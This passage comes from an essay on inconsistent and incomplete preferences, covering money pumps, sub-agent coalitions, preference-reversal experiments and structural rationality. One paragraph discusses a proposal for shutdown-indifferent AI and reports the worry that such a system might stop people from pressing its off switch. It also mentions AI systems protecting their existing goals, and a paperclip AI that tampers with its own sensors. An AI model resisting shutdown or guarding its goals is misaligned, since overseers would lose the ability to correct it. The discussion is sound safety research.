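Thornley replied that Omar can get these benefits without completing his preferences, by comparing whole sequences of swaps and rejecting any sequence if another available one is at least as good for every part and better for some part. Thornley calls this the Caprice Rule, after Brian Weatherson's rule of the same name for people who work with several sets of probabilities at once. Omar may choose arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. If he has tinned soup and knows he can swap it for a pie and then swap the pie for fresh soup, under the rule he should not end up with tinned soup.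 He can stop at the pie or go on to the fresh soup, and he still has no preference between them.

The rule can also deal with tomorrow's two offers if Omar judges each plan by its average results:

| Plan | Taste | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept either offer | +1 | +1 |
| Accept only the tasty offer | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the healthy offer | −0.5 | +1.5 |

Accepting either offer is better for each part than refusing both, so the rule excludes refusing both. It allows the other three plans, and he has no preference among them. His parts can avoid the loss and keep their vetoes simply by voting on plans instead of single offers.

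Thornley argues that if Omar can't see the later offers coming, he won't know what he has missed, so missing it gives him no reason to change his preferences. Similarly, nobody has to rethink their preferences because they failed to buy what turned out to be the winning lottery ticket. This fits the usual standard for such arguments, which, according to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, must work against someone who knows in advance which decisions are coming.

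Wentworth replied that people can look ahead without knowing which offers they will get. Thornley suggested treating the uncertain future as a gamble. Omar would compare tinned soup with "pie, and an even chance of being able to swap it for fresh soup". If he has no preference between these, he can keep the tinned soup without breaking the rule.

A commenter disagreed, because taking the pie could turn out better than keeping the tinned soup and could never turn out worse. Thornley showed that the principle behind this argument leads to a cycle. Suppose a coin toss gives Omar a slightly worse pie on heads and fresh soup on tails. By the commenter's principle, the ordinary pie is better than this toss, because it is better on heads and there is a gap on tails. The toss is better than tinned soup, because it is better on tails and there is a gap on heads. By the same reasoning, tinned soup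 is better than a toss between slightly worse soup and a slightly better pie, and that toss is better than the ordinary pie.

Philosophers still disagree about gambles of this kind. Suppose a coin decides which of two closed boxes contains a voucher for fresh soup and which a voucher for a pie, and a pound is then added to the left-hand box. Both boxes offer the same chances of soup and pie, but the left-hand one always has a pound more. However the coin lands, Omar would be comparing soup with pie, and an extra pound isn't enough to make him prefer either one. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that he must prefer the box with the pound. The opposing principle allows him to have no preference between the boxes, because he would have none between their contents whichever way the coin landed.

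The opposing principle would also allow Omar to refuse the deal about tomorrow's offers, because each possible result is better for one part and worse for the other. Francis and Gustafsson's argument removes that justification for refusing, though their own principle doesn't require him to accept. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues that gaps in people's preferences already expose them to losing trades, and that their preferences will also violate transitivity if they never count an option as worse when it can't turn out worse.

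### Whether a plan counts as a preference

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formalises the defence of gaps. His rule lets people follow any plan they find acceptable, unless it is worse than another such plan they could have followed earlier. He proves that people with gaps who use this rule won't end up with a plan that is worse than another available one. This holds both for people who keep revising their plans and for people who predict their own later choices. In cases involving uncertainty, the proof for the first group also assumes that their plans don't affect the chances.

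Petersen then asks whether repeated choices could gradually fill the gaps. After giving up fresh soup, Omar can no longer trade his pie for tinned soup, so he acts as if he preferred the pie. Petersen argues that when people know which choices may come, this isn't a new preference, because they are carrying out the plan they picked. When unforeseen choices come up, some gaps may in effect close. But suppose the options fall into groups, such that a person can compare any two options in the same group and none in different groups. Petersen proves that the person will always remain free to choose between the best options of each group, which for Omar are fresh soup and the pie.

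However, most menus don't divide so neatly. If the office adds a salmon salad that scores 6 for taste and 5 for health, Omar can compare it with both the tinned soup and the pie, but he still can't compare the soup with the pie. The menu no longer divides into groups, so this proof doesn't apply.

In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the gaps matter little if, once a person chooses a plan, they act as though the gaps had closed. For example, if Omar plans to accept either offer, he acts like someone who gives taste and health equal weight. If he plans to accept only the tasty one, he acts like someone who gives taste more than three quarters of the weight. Nobody watching him carry out his plan could tell that he had been equally willing to follow another of the three.

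Petersen answers that choosing one option doesn't show that the alternatives were worse. He describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it would have been just as happy to set off towards the water. Petersen's argument is the stronger one for judging a charge of inconsistency. If Omar accepts only tasty offers this month and only healthy ones next month, we shouldn't infer that he held two contradictory rankings, because he may have had the same gap all along.

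Wentworth was more interested in predicting behaviour, partly because of advanced AI. Thornley had proposed giving an AI system gaps between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, so that it would have no reason to spend resources on pressing or protecting its off switch. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such a system might fill in those gaps. Wentworth also worried that it might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the switch, and then stop people from pressing it. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements to prevent this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers usually train AI systems on comparisons in which people must pick one of two answers, so the data can't show when someone found the answers incomparable. In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard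 Ngo suggests that AI systems might try to protect their existing goals, which would keep those goals from merging into one.

### Coalitions

Ngo thinks of an agent as a coalition of parts that cooperate and compete, and he doubts that the parts should want to merge into a single maximiser. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and value every slice as much as the last. If they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will give all the cake to whoever has more weight. If their weights are equal, it won't care who gets the cake, and a tiny bribe could persuade it to give everything to Alice. Ngo would have them agree on a procedure instead, such as one cutting the cake and the other choosing a piece, which gives each some control and little reason to lie or back out.

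A commenter replied that if Alice values every slice equally, she should accept an even chance of slightly more than twice as much cake. If later slices are worth less to her and Bob, maximising the sum will usually divide the cake between them. This answers the complaint about unfairness but not the one about trust, because Alice still has to rely on Bob to report his wishes honestly and to keep the agreement if he loses.

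Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every part would gain by joining a coalition. They represent each part by the probabilities it gives to outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. The logarithm of an outcome's probability measures how good that outcome is for the part. They compare two ways to combine the parts. One averages their probabilities. The other raises each probability to a power that reflects the part's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add to 1.

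Suppose two parts of Jill both strongly favour tea but disagree about coffee and juice:

| | Tea | Coffee | Juice | Average score for each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part alone | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.358 |
| Other part alone | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.358 |
| Averaging | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.445 |
| Multiplying | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | −0.318 |

If the two parts have equal weights, averaging their probabilities leaves both worse off, while multiplying them leaves both better off. Multiplication works a little like a veto, because a very low probability from one part sharply lowers the result. A drink that either part dislikes therefore becomes less likely, and the drink they both like becomes more likely.

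Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some parts better off without making others worse off, and that multiplying can make every part better off only if there are at least three possible outcomes. If tea and coffee were the only drinks, for example, the combined probability of tea would lie between the probabilities that the two parts give it. If one part gave tea 0.9 and the other 0.7, the first would be worse off, and if the parts favoured different drinks, both would be worse off.

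The theory was built for neural networks and depends on treating a part's predictions as its preferences. This is questionable for people, who often expect things they dread. Even within the theory, a coalition isn't always possible. Lee and colleagues show that for some groups of parts, no choice of weights makes every member better off than it would be alone.

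## Testing whether the inconsistency costs anything

Unlike the gaps in Omar's preferences, a cycle can force a loss on the person who has it.

### The money pump

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) introduced Mr. S, the candidate whose preferences among three academic posts form a cycle, in a story about a cynical department head. The head knows that Mr. S prefers the associate post to the assistant post, and offers to arrange it for $25. Mr. S pays. The head then offers him the full professorship for another $25, and Mr. S pays again. As he leaves, the head calls him back, having realized that Mr. S would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor. If Mr. S pays another $25, he will have the post he began with and $75 less.

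The same trick works on a mind with parts. When Samira's parts vote on her holiday, she prefers Crete to the Alps, Barcelona to Crete, and the Alps to Barcelona. Suppose she has booked the Alps and a travel agent charges £1 for each change. She pays to switch to Crete, then to Barcelona, then back to the Alps. She now has her original holiday and £3 less. All her parts can object, since each would rather have the Alps without paying the £3.

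The pump works on anyone who prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z, provided the payments are too small to change those preferences. If each payment is 1, the chooser must prefer y − 1 to x, z − 2 to y − 1, and x − 3 to z − 2. The preferences must also last until the trades end. Davidson and colleagues would withdraw their criticism of Mr. S if he had changed his mind about the posts along the way.

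### Seeing the offers coming

Samira might refuse to start if she knew what the travel agent was planning. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, works out what such a person would do. Suppose she knows that the agent has three offers to make and will leave as soon as she refuses one. She also expects to follow her preferences each time, so she can reason backwards from the last offer:

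- At the third offer, she would have Barcelona and have paid £2. She would pay another £1 for the Alps, because she prefers the Alps to Barcelona.
- At the second offer, she would have Crete and have paid £1. Accepting Barcelona would lead her on to the Alps at a total cost of £3. She prefers Crete for £1, so she would refuse.
- At the first offer, she has the Alps. Accepting would get her Crete for £1, which she prefers, so she accepts.

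She therefore trades once and stops. She has spent £1 on a holiday she prefers to the one she had, and nobody has exploited her.

Now suppose the agent is persistent. He will call three times whatever she does, and if she refuses an offer, he will repeat it on his next visit. The result depends only on how many changes she makes:

| Changes | Holiday | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alps | £0 |
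| 1 | Crete | £1 |
| 2 | Barcelona | £2 |
| 3 | Alps | £3 |

Samira prefers each line of this table to the line above it, so on the agent's last visit she will accept whatever he offers. On his second visit, she knows she will make one more change later. She is therefore choosing between two changes in total and three if she has already made one, or between one and two if she hasn't made any. In both cases she prefers the larger number and accepts. On his first visit, she knows she will accept both later offers, so she is choosing between two changes and three, and she accepts again. She pays £3 for the holiday she already had, even though she foresaw that she would. Rabinowicz has proved that the same thing happens with more options and more rounds.

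This reasoning requires Samira to trust that she will choose sensibly later, even after a series of choices that no sensible person would have made. Many theorists think that is too much to assume, so Rabinowicz gives another example, in which she has to trust herself only as long as she has made no mistakes. This time the agent *pays* Samira £1 for each change but leads her round the cycle the other way, from the Alps to Barcelona, then to Crete, then back to the Alps. If she refuses a change, he leaves. She would refuse the last change, because she prefers Crete with £2 to the Alps with £3. Knowing this, she would also refuse the second change, and so she refuses the first and misses out on a free £3.

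### Deciding on all the offers together

Samira loses in these examples because she answers the offers one at a time. If she decided about all three visits at once, she would never choose three changes, since refusing every offer gets her the same holiday for £3 less.

Rabinowicz concludes that money pumps give people a reason to avoid cyclic preferences if they are going to make their decisions separately, but don't show that such preferences are irrational in themselves. Consistent preferences protect these people from losses they could otherwise avoid only by deciding everything together. Most people need some protection of this kind, because considering a long series of decisions at once is hard, and making sure they will stick to the plan is harder.

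This reverses Eld's 2024 claim that talk of inconsistent preferences makes sense only for people who presume they are monolithic. Someone who made every decision as part of one plan could have cyclic preferences and never lose money to the travel agent, so consistency matters most to people whose decisions are less unified.

However, Rabinowicz calls a mind "disunified" if it makes its decisions separately, whether or not it has parts with different preferences. So a person with no parts is disunified if they deal with each offer as it arrives, while Omar's mind is unified when his parts vote on whole plans instead of single swaps. Still, having parts can make it harder for a mind to make its decisions together, especially if the parts take turns.

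Irene can lose money even without a travel agent. Suppose that every evening for a week she buys a padlock, and every midnight she breaks it and eats. The eater in her would rather have had the meals without the padlocks. The dieter would have preferred no meals but, given that she ate anyway, would rather have saved the money. Their disagreement leaves them both worse off than if she had bought no padlocks.

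### Whether the loss proves a fault

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that cyclic preferences were irrational but that the example of the persistent travel agent doesn't prove it. As Rabinowicz reports his argument, Samira never turns down a better option than the one she takes. On the agent's first visit she can predict her later answers but can't control them, so she can't choose then to refuse all three offers. Hedden defended the Russian nobleman in much the same way. Levi compared the £3 to a tax on having certain preferences, and saw no general reason to change one's preferences to avoid a tax, just as the fox in the fable has no reason to decide that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

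Rabinowicz answers by changing the example. Suppose Samira *could* settle all three answers on the first visit and would stick to them, but never thinks of doing so. She then has a better option. Levi replied that the fault then lies in how she deliberates, because it is irrational to ignore available options. If so, we should blame her deciding separately, not her preferences.

Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, since people ignore available options in almost every decision. A man deciding whether to have a second cup of coffee doesn't compare all the ways he could spend the rest of the day with and without it. Rabinowicz would require only that the options people consider cover every possibility, and that if any options are certain to turn out better than one they consider, they also consider at least one of those. Samira meets both requirements when she considers whether to accept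 or refuse a single offer. Refusing all three offers is certain to turn out better than accepting all three, but she isn't considering either of those plans.

This defence works well for the first round. If the agent starts again the following week, Samira has a receipt showing that she paid £3, and she still has the same holiday as before, so it is much harder to excuse her for not considering a blanket refusal. Her preferences and her way of deciding are now both costing her money, and she could stop the loss by changing either.

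### Benign and vicious cycles

Levi's own argument against cycles doesn't rely on trades. If Samira has to choose from all three holidays, she will prefer another holiday to whichever one she picks, so she can't choose rationally. Davidson and colleagues had used the same argument against Mr. S before they introduced the head of department. They held that a rational choice is one where the chooser prefers no other available option, and Mr. S has no such choice.

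Rabinowicz replies that a preference between two options is about what someone would choose if those were the only two, and doesn't settle what they would choose from a larger set. He calls a cycle benign if at least one of its options is still worth choosing when the person considers them all together, and vicious if none is. Suppose that when Samira has only two holidays to choose from, she counts how many of her parts prefer each. When she has all three to choose from, she sees that counting won't produce a winner, so she adds up how much her parts care about each and books the Alps. Her cycle is benign because the Alps are still worth choosing when she considers all three holidays together.

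Levi could object that Samira has booked the Alps even though she admits she would choose Crete if those were the only two options. Rabinowicz concedes that his standard for what is worth choosing may seem extremely permissive. But it does show that a cycle need not leave a person unable to decide, and a critic can find out whether it does by presenting all the options at once. However, a benign cycle does not protect Samira from the persistent agent, who never lets her choose from all three holidays, only between two final results at a time.

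Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept that being open to a money pump is at least a nuisance, but argue that removing a cycle can sometimes be worse than keeping it. To judge whether a cycle is worth removing, we need some idea of how large the losses are in practice.

### Losses in the laboratory

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for people who had lost money through cyclic preferences. They found 107 articles, but none described anyone whom a trader had repeatedly exploited in this way.

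They found better evidence about another inconsistency, in which people choose one gamble over a second but put a higher price on the second. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, although it doesn't depend on time passing. In a well-known example, the safer bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

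A trader can exploit this. Suppose a woman values the safer of two bets at $3 and the riskier at $5, but would choose the safer one. The trader sells her the riskier bet for $5, exchanges it for the safer one, and buys that back for $3. She no longer has a bet and is $2 poorer.

Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related effects, of which only four tested whether reversals cost people anything. In one of these, Chu and Chu (1990) traded with participants in the way just described. After at most two transactions, the number of reversals fell from 39 to 5. In a group with no limit on transactions, it fell from 55 to 1 after three. In Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds of trading and was below 5% after the ninth. In Cherry and Shogren (2007), reversals disappeared after three rounds in all but 2 of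 54 participants. Only Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) found that reversals became no less frequent, but reversals were already uncommon in that experiment, and trading cut their average cost by 39%.

So people can lose money through inconsistency, but they soon stop when someone makes the loss obvious. They may learn more slowly without a trader. Arkes and colleagues report that reversals became much rarer over five rounds of one of the repeated auctions in Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1993). But Arkes and colleagues also report an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which reversals were just as common after six rounds with real money. Irene has even less to help her learn, since she pays for her padlocks a few pounds at a time and nobody adds up the bill.

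Arkes and colleagues also asked the roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for examples of harmful inconsistency. They received ten suggestions and thought only one new study deserved a closer look. They warn that this lack of evidence doesn't prove that inconsistency is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or they may have looked for it, found none and been unable to publish the result.

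Inconsistent people may even earn more in some circumstances. Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011) gave more than 800 people 72 decision problems. Those who violated consistency over time and the standard theory of choice under risk earned more on average than the others, even after the researchers allowed for household income and attitudes to risk. The result depends on which problems the researchers set, so it doesn't show that inconsistent people generally do better.

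Arkes and colleagues also describe a mathematical model of an animal looking for food in winter, when it may starve or meet a predator. For some levels of stored energy, the choices between feeding places that give it the best chance of survival form a cycle. The model shows that a cycle in someone's choices is not enough to prove that they are choosing badly, but it doesn't show that people's cycles are useful.

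### Consistency and wealth

Outside the laboratory, economists look for contradictions in what people buy. Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2 in one week, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears for £10. The next week apples cost £2 and pears £1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears, again for £10. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for £8. Her first purchase suggests that she prefers the basket with more pears, and her second suggests the opposite.

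A trader who knew this could buy each basket in the week when it cost £8 and sell it to her at the other week's price of £10. He would make £4 from her £20 of spending, or 20%. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, introduced an index based on this idea and applied it to records of household food spending. They found many contradictions, but a trader could mostly have extracted only small amounts. According to *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024), the amount a trader could extract is a useful measure of how far someone departs from maximising a utility function. It is only a potential loss, however, because shoppers don't face such a trader.

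A better-known study, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013), examined whether inconsistent people end up poorer. It gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 decisions each. In each decision, they divided points between two accounts, knowing that a random draw would determine which account counted. The exchange rate between the accounts varied, like the prices of apples and pears. The researchers then calculated how far they would have to shrink each person's budgets to remove all the contradictions. For the shopper with the apples and pears, that would be 20%, giving her a consistency score of 0.8. The participants averaged 0.881.

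The main analysis of wealth covered 517 households. Households whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth on average, after controlling for current income, education, occupation and family circumstances. The link hardly changed when the researchers also accounted for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live.

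Choi and colleagues interpret the correlation as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions, but it can't show that contradictory preferences made anyone poorer. Money worries might make people careless in the experiment, or being good with numbers might help people both in the experiment and with saving. The researchers also note that participants can get a low score by miscalculating or by failing to carry out the choice they intended. Some of the inconsistent participants may therefore have had consistent preferences and made mistakes in following them.

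A high consistency score doesn't guarantee good decisions. Someone who puts every point into the same account, even when points there are much more expensive, gets a perfect score because their choices never contradict each other. Of the 1,182 participants, 29 did this almost every time. The researchers also calculated a stricter score that penalised such choices, but it didn't improve their predictions of wealth.

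If the score measures a general ability, people who are consistent in an experiment should also be consistent elsewhere. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The customers made 22 decisions like those in the Dutch study, and their scores did not correlate with the consistency of their meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months. In a second experiment with 302 other customers, people who were consistent when dividing money between two risky accounts also tended to be consistent when sharing money with a stranger (a correlation of 0.41) and when choosing between ham and tomatoes (0.31).

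Supermarket purchases are a rough guide to preferences, which may partly explain the missing correlation. Using a standard statistical test, Chen and colleagues could distinguish 77% of the customers' decisions about risk from random choices, but only 23% of their shopping records. Even so, the results are evidence against treating consistency as a single ability that people use in every area of life. A critic who finds that Ash's choices between gambles are inconsistent has learned very little about how well Ash shops.

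## Inconsistency as a sign of a problem that cannot be fixed

Suppose Irene has tried padlocks, late suppers and a hypnotist, and nothing has worked. Her doctor now thinks the tablets she takes for her knee make her ravenous at night, and she can't stop taking them. She will keep deciding at ten o'clock not to eat and reaching for the hammer at midnight. The commenter who answered Eld in 2024 would still call her inconsistency a sign of a problem, even though nobody can fix it.

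When Irene's sister calls her inconsistent, she could mean any of these:

- Something is going wrong.
- Irene ought to put it right.
- Irene is to blame.

The principle that "ought implies can" separates these claims, which are easy to confuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* explains that, on this principle, a person's limitations also limit what the person ought to do. If Irene can't bring her midnight behaviour into line with her judgement, it is false that she ought to, and it would be unfair to blame her for failing. But something can still be going wrong. A clock with a worn gear loses ten minutes a day even if nobody makes replacement gears any more, and its owner needs to know this so that she can allow for the error.

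The excuse covers only what Irene can't do. She may be unable to stop the hunger but able to stop buying cheesecake. A person can also be to blame for something they did earlier. A man who is too drunk to drive his wife to hospital is still at fault if he had promised to stay sober. And under some theories of rationality, human limitations don't affect the standard. Irene can then fall short of an ideal she is unable to meet, but knowing this doesn't help her decide what to do tonight.

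### The author who expects a mistake

The philosopher David Makinson described a similar problem about belief in 1965. An author has written a history book containing 300 statements. She has checked each one and is 99% sure of it, so she believes them all. But she also writes in the preface that the book must contain a mistake somewhere, and she believes that too. If the statements are independent of one another, the chance that all 300 are true is

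0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So she is right to expect a mistake. But her beliefs can't all be true, because if every statement in the book is correct, the preface is wrong.

She could restore consistency by dropping one of the 300 beliefs, but each is very probably true and she doesn't know which to drop. She could also decide that her book is perfect, which would be conceited. Either change would leave her with a worse picture of the world, so it is hard to say that she ought to make it, or to blame her for refusing. Still, at least one of her beliefs is false, and she can act on that by asking a specialist to read the proofs and by not betting heavily on all the statements being true.

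The parallel with preferences is imperfect, because inconsistent preferences don't guarantee a false belief. The author also expected a mistake before she noticed any inconsistency, so she learns nothing new from noticing it. An inconsistency is a useful warning only if it occurs more often when something is wrong than when nothing is.

### What the warning may point to

Sometimes one of the preferences is based on a false belief. Tomasz prefers flat A to flat B because the rent is lower, B to C because it gets more light, and C to A because A is on a noisy road. But the council closed the road to lorries last year. When he learns this, he prefers A to C, and the cycle disappears. You can find such a belief by asking the reason for each preference, checking the facts and asking again. If Tomasz had still preferred C to A, the noise would have been at most part of his reason.

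The person may also have decided without consulting some part of themselves. Every month Leila volunteers for evening shifts and then begs her colleagues to take them. She thinks about money when she fills in the sign-up form, and about her son's bedtime only when the rota arrives. She could try picturing his bedtime while she fills in the form. If she then signs up for fewer shifts and works them all, the part of her that cares about bedtime had been left out of the decision. If she signs up for just as many and begs again, her inconsistency has some other explanation.

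She may be like the man who prefers on Sunday to run at six on Monday, but prefers on Monday to sleep. He already knows what running and sleeping are like, so more information or advice wouldn't help. His inconsistency is a sign that he won't follow his plan. The best evidence of whether he will run is his record on past Mondays, but a friend could also offer him a £20 bet that he will. If he refuses, he doesn't expect to go. He may never learn to like early mornings, but he can stop arranging to meet people in the park at six.

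An inconsistency may also be a false alarm. A decorator shows Yusuf three nearly identical blues in pairs, and his answers form a cycle. Someone answering by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. If Yusuf's cycle has vanished or reversed a week later, he was probably guessing. If it comes back every week, he has an odd but stable taste, which he can ignore if he would be happy with any of the three blues on his wall. It makes sense to consider other explanations before deciding that a cycle doesn't matter, since a person who is tired of being questioned will be tempted to decide this right away.

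### Whether there is any reason to be consistent

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that people have any reason to be consistent as such. His argument relies on the distinction between substantive and structural rationality, which Way (2022) explains in *Fitting Things Together*, a review of a book by Alex Worsnip, one of Kolodny's main opponents. People are substantively rational when they respond correctly to reasons, for instance by believing what their evidence supports. They are structurally rational, or coherent, when their attitudes fit together.

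According to Daoust's *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality*, Kolodny's argument starts from how people make up their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. To resolve the conflict, Ravi has to think about taxes. If he finds good reasons to think that income taxes are legitimate, those are his reasons for giving up the other belief. Once he has followed the reasons about taxes, a further reason to be consistent would be redundant.

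Consistency can also be dangerous. Another of the encyclopedia's examples is Ali, who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself can't. Ali could become consistent by deciding that he can fly, but then he might step off a roof.

Kolodny's argument casts doubt on the claim that people ought to remove their inconsistencies, but Ali's inconsistency is still an excellent sign that something is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think incoherence is just a guarantee that something is wrong. Evidence can never adequately support both a belief and its opposite, so anyone who holds both must hold at least one without adequate support. A person could agree with Kolodny that consistency doesn't matter in itself and still look for the unsupported belief.

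The guarantee has exceptions. The author's evidence supports each of her beliefs, including the one about the mistake. The encyclopedia's exception concerns plans. Suppose you are free to go to the supermarket or stay at home, and you can get there only by bike. You intend to go and know that you need the bike, but you don't intend to get on it. Your reasons permit each of these attitudes on its own, but together they are incoherent.

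Samira's cycle is like this too. Each of her preferences between holidays is reasonable on its own, so the fault may lie in how she combines the wishes of her parts.

Kolodny's doubts don't help Irene much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality*, they cover requirements such as having consistent beliefs and intending the means to one's ends, but he accepts the rule against akrasia, or weakness of will. Irene breaks that rule when she picks up the hammer against her own judgement.

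Worsnip, who defends requirements of coherence, calls a set of attitudes incoherent if it is part of their nature that anyone who holds them all is disposed to give up at least one under "conditions of full transparency". Under these conditions, people know that they hold the attitudes and have them consciously in mind, without self-deception or mental fragmentation. This definition suits a divided mind fairly well. The club treasurer may keep his two beliefs about the balance for months, but they are incoherent because he would drop one if he had both clearly in view.

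Worsnip replies to Kolodny that people seldom decide one thing at a time. Someone on her way to a party thinks about whether to drink and whether to drive home. There may be good reasons for each, but she should rule out doing both before she weighs those reasons. Worsnip thinks incoherent combinations of attitudes should be off-limits in the same way. Consistency doesn't favour either of Ravi's beliefs about tax, so it isn't among his reasons for holding either one. It only means that he shouldn't consider keeping both.

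Some defenders also reject the demand for a general reason to be consistent. Worsnip thinks it is enough to have some reason against each thing that coherence forbids, though the reasons may differ from case to case. Southwood, in *Vindicating the Normativity of Rationality*, argues that asking "why be rational?" is a mistake like asking "why be moral?", because rational requirements don't need an independent justification.

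Daoust objects that Worsnip's advice can make an imperfect person worse off. His example is Anna, who knows that the chance of something, say rain, is 60% but can't get her own confidence in it below 80%. She can still choose how confident to be that it will stay dry. Daoust scores each confidence level c by its expected squared distance from the truth, where q is the actual chance:

Expected error = q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²

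Adding the errors for "rain" and "dry" gives these totals:

| | Confidence in rain | Confidence in dry weather | Total expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal | 0.8 is too high; 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Anna, inconsistent | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Anna, consistent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

Anna does better with two numbers that add up to 120% than with two that add up to 100%. Worsnip could reply that Anna isn't deliberating about rain, since she can't change her mind about it. But she is choosing the other number, and she knows that the best choice makes the pair inconsistent.

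Anna could become consistent, but she shouldn't, because it would make her less accurate. Irene is in a similar position, since she could become perfectly consistent by giving up the diet and eating cheesecake at ten o'clock as well. In both cases, the inconsistency is still a sign of a fault. Anna's 120% shows that at least one of her confidence levels is wrong, and the wrong one is the one she can't change.

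### Whether the person has reason to care

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is that people who have them can lose money. One forum writer asked why the loser should mind. Samira lost £3 to the travel agent, but she liked each change she paid for. Why should she believe the judgement that she wasted the money rather than the judgements that each change was worth making?

The writer thought one inconsistency might spread to the rest of a person's preferences. Suppose a man is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to him, it is worth both one apple and two apples. He can move between almost any two collections of goods through a series of swaps that he doesn't mind, so he seems to value everything equally, much as everything follows from a contradiction in logic. He would then have no more reason to become more consistent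 than to become less consistent. The writer wasn't sure that inconsistency always spreads this far, and noticed that slightly inconsistent people don't seem to be indifferent to everything and tend to become more consistent over time.

The man's swaps don't prove that he values everything equally, since he would refuse to swap $2 for $1 directly. We can conclude that the two amounts are worth the same to him only by combining his comparisons of each with the apple, and he is being criticised because his comparisons can't be consistently combined.

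The question about Samira's £3 remains, and a mind with parts can answer it better than an undivided one. At each step, one of her parts was outvoted. Her exercise part, for instance, never wanted to leave the Alps for Crete. But none of them wanted to lose the money. She can trust the judgement that she wasted it because it is the only one on which her parts agree. This gives her a reason to avoid the loss, which she could do by not answering the travel agent's calls, but it doesn't yet give her a reason to get rid of the cycle.

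### Inconsistency as a safeguard

A forum post from January 2026 suggested that people might be worse off without their inconsistencies. We judge how our lives are going by inner signs, such as feeling successful, and these signs are often easier to improve than our lives. Similarly, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips could connect its sensors to a simple simulator and observe simulated paperclips forever. The post asked what stops people from doing something similar until it kills them.

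The post gives the example of Alice, who wants to be successful. She plans to apply only to a worse university that is sure to accept her, because a rejection from a prestigious one would make her feel like a failure. Then she feels a twinge of guilt, because a friend might think less of her for not trying, and she applies to the prestigious one after all. Her goals of feeling successful and looking successful to her friend conflict, and this conflict pushes her towards actual success. In the post's model, she switches between the goals depending on how strongly she identifies with each. This hedges against the possibility that her favourite goal is a bad guide, as an investor hedges by buying several shares.

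Some commenters doubted that people need this protection. One thought that most people fool themselves quite a bit, and that when they don't, it is because they care about the real thing. Another suggested that people want their inner signs to match the world, which would give them a reason not to tamper with the signs even if none of their goals conflicted. The post's author agreed that people fool themselves all the time, but wanted to know why they stop short of disaster.

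Another objection concerned active inference, the theory the post builds on. In this theory, creatures act to make what they observe match what they expect, so their expectations work as preferences. The author thought the theory treats these preferences as fixed and so can't explain people's uncertainty about what they want. A commenter replied that only the deepest preferences, such as those about body temperature, need to be fixed, and that the rest can change without any special explanation.

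A further comment asked whether Alice's two goals could fit into a single utility function, and they could. If applying lowers her feeling of success by 2 but raises her friend's opinion of her by 3, she can add the two and apply every time, with perfectly consistent preferences. If only one goal guided her at a time, she would apply only when she was thinking of her friend. So the second goal protects her, and here the inconsistency weakens that protection. Alternating between the goals helps only if one would otherwise far outweigh the other. If applying lowered her feeling of success by 10, she would never apply if she added the two, but she sometimes would if she alternated between them.

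The post presents this as a hypothesis to formalise and test. Even if the hypothesis is right, Alice's guilt is a useful warning, because it draws her attention to the difference between feeling successful and being successful. She would lose that warning if she resolved the conflict by learning not to care what her friend thinks.

### What people do about their own inconsistencies

The commenter of 2024 also said that people *tend* to treat an inconsistency as a sign of a problem. Researchers have tested this with gambles, following a famous example from the 1950s. The economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage two choices, which Savage later set out as a lottery with 100 tickets:

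| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice, riskier | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
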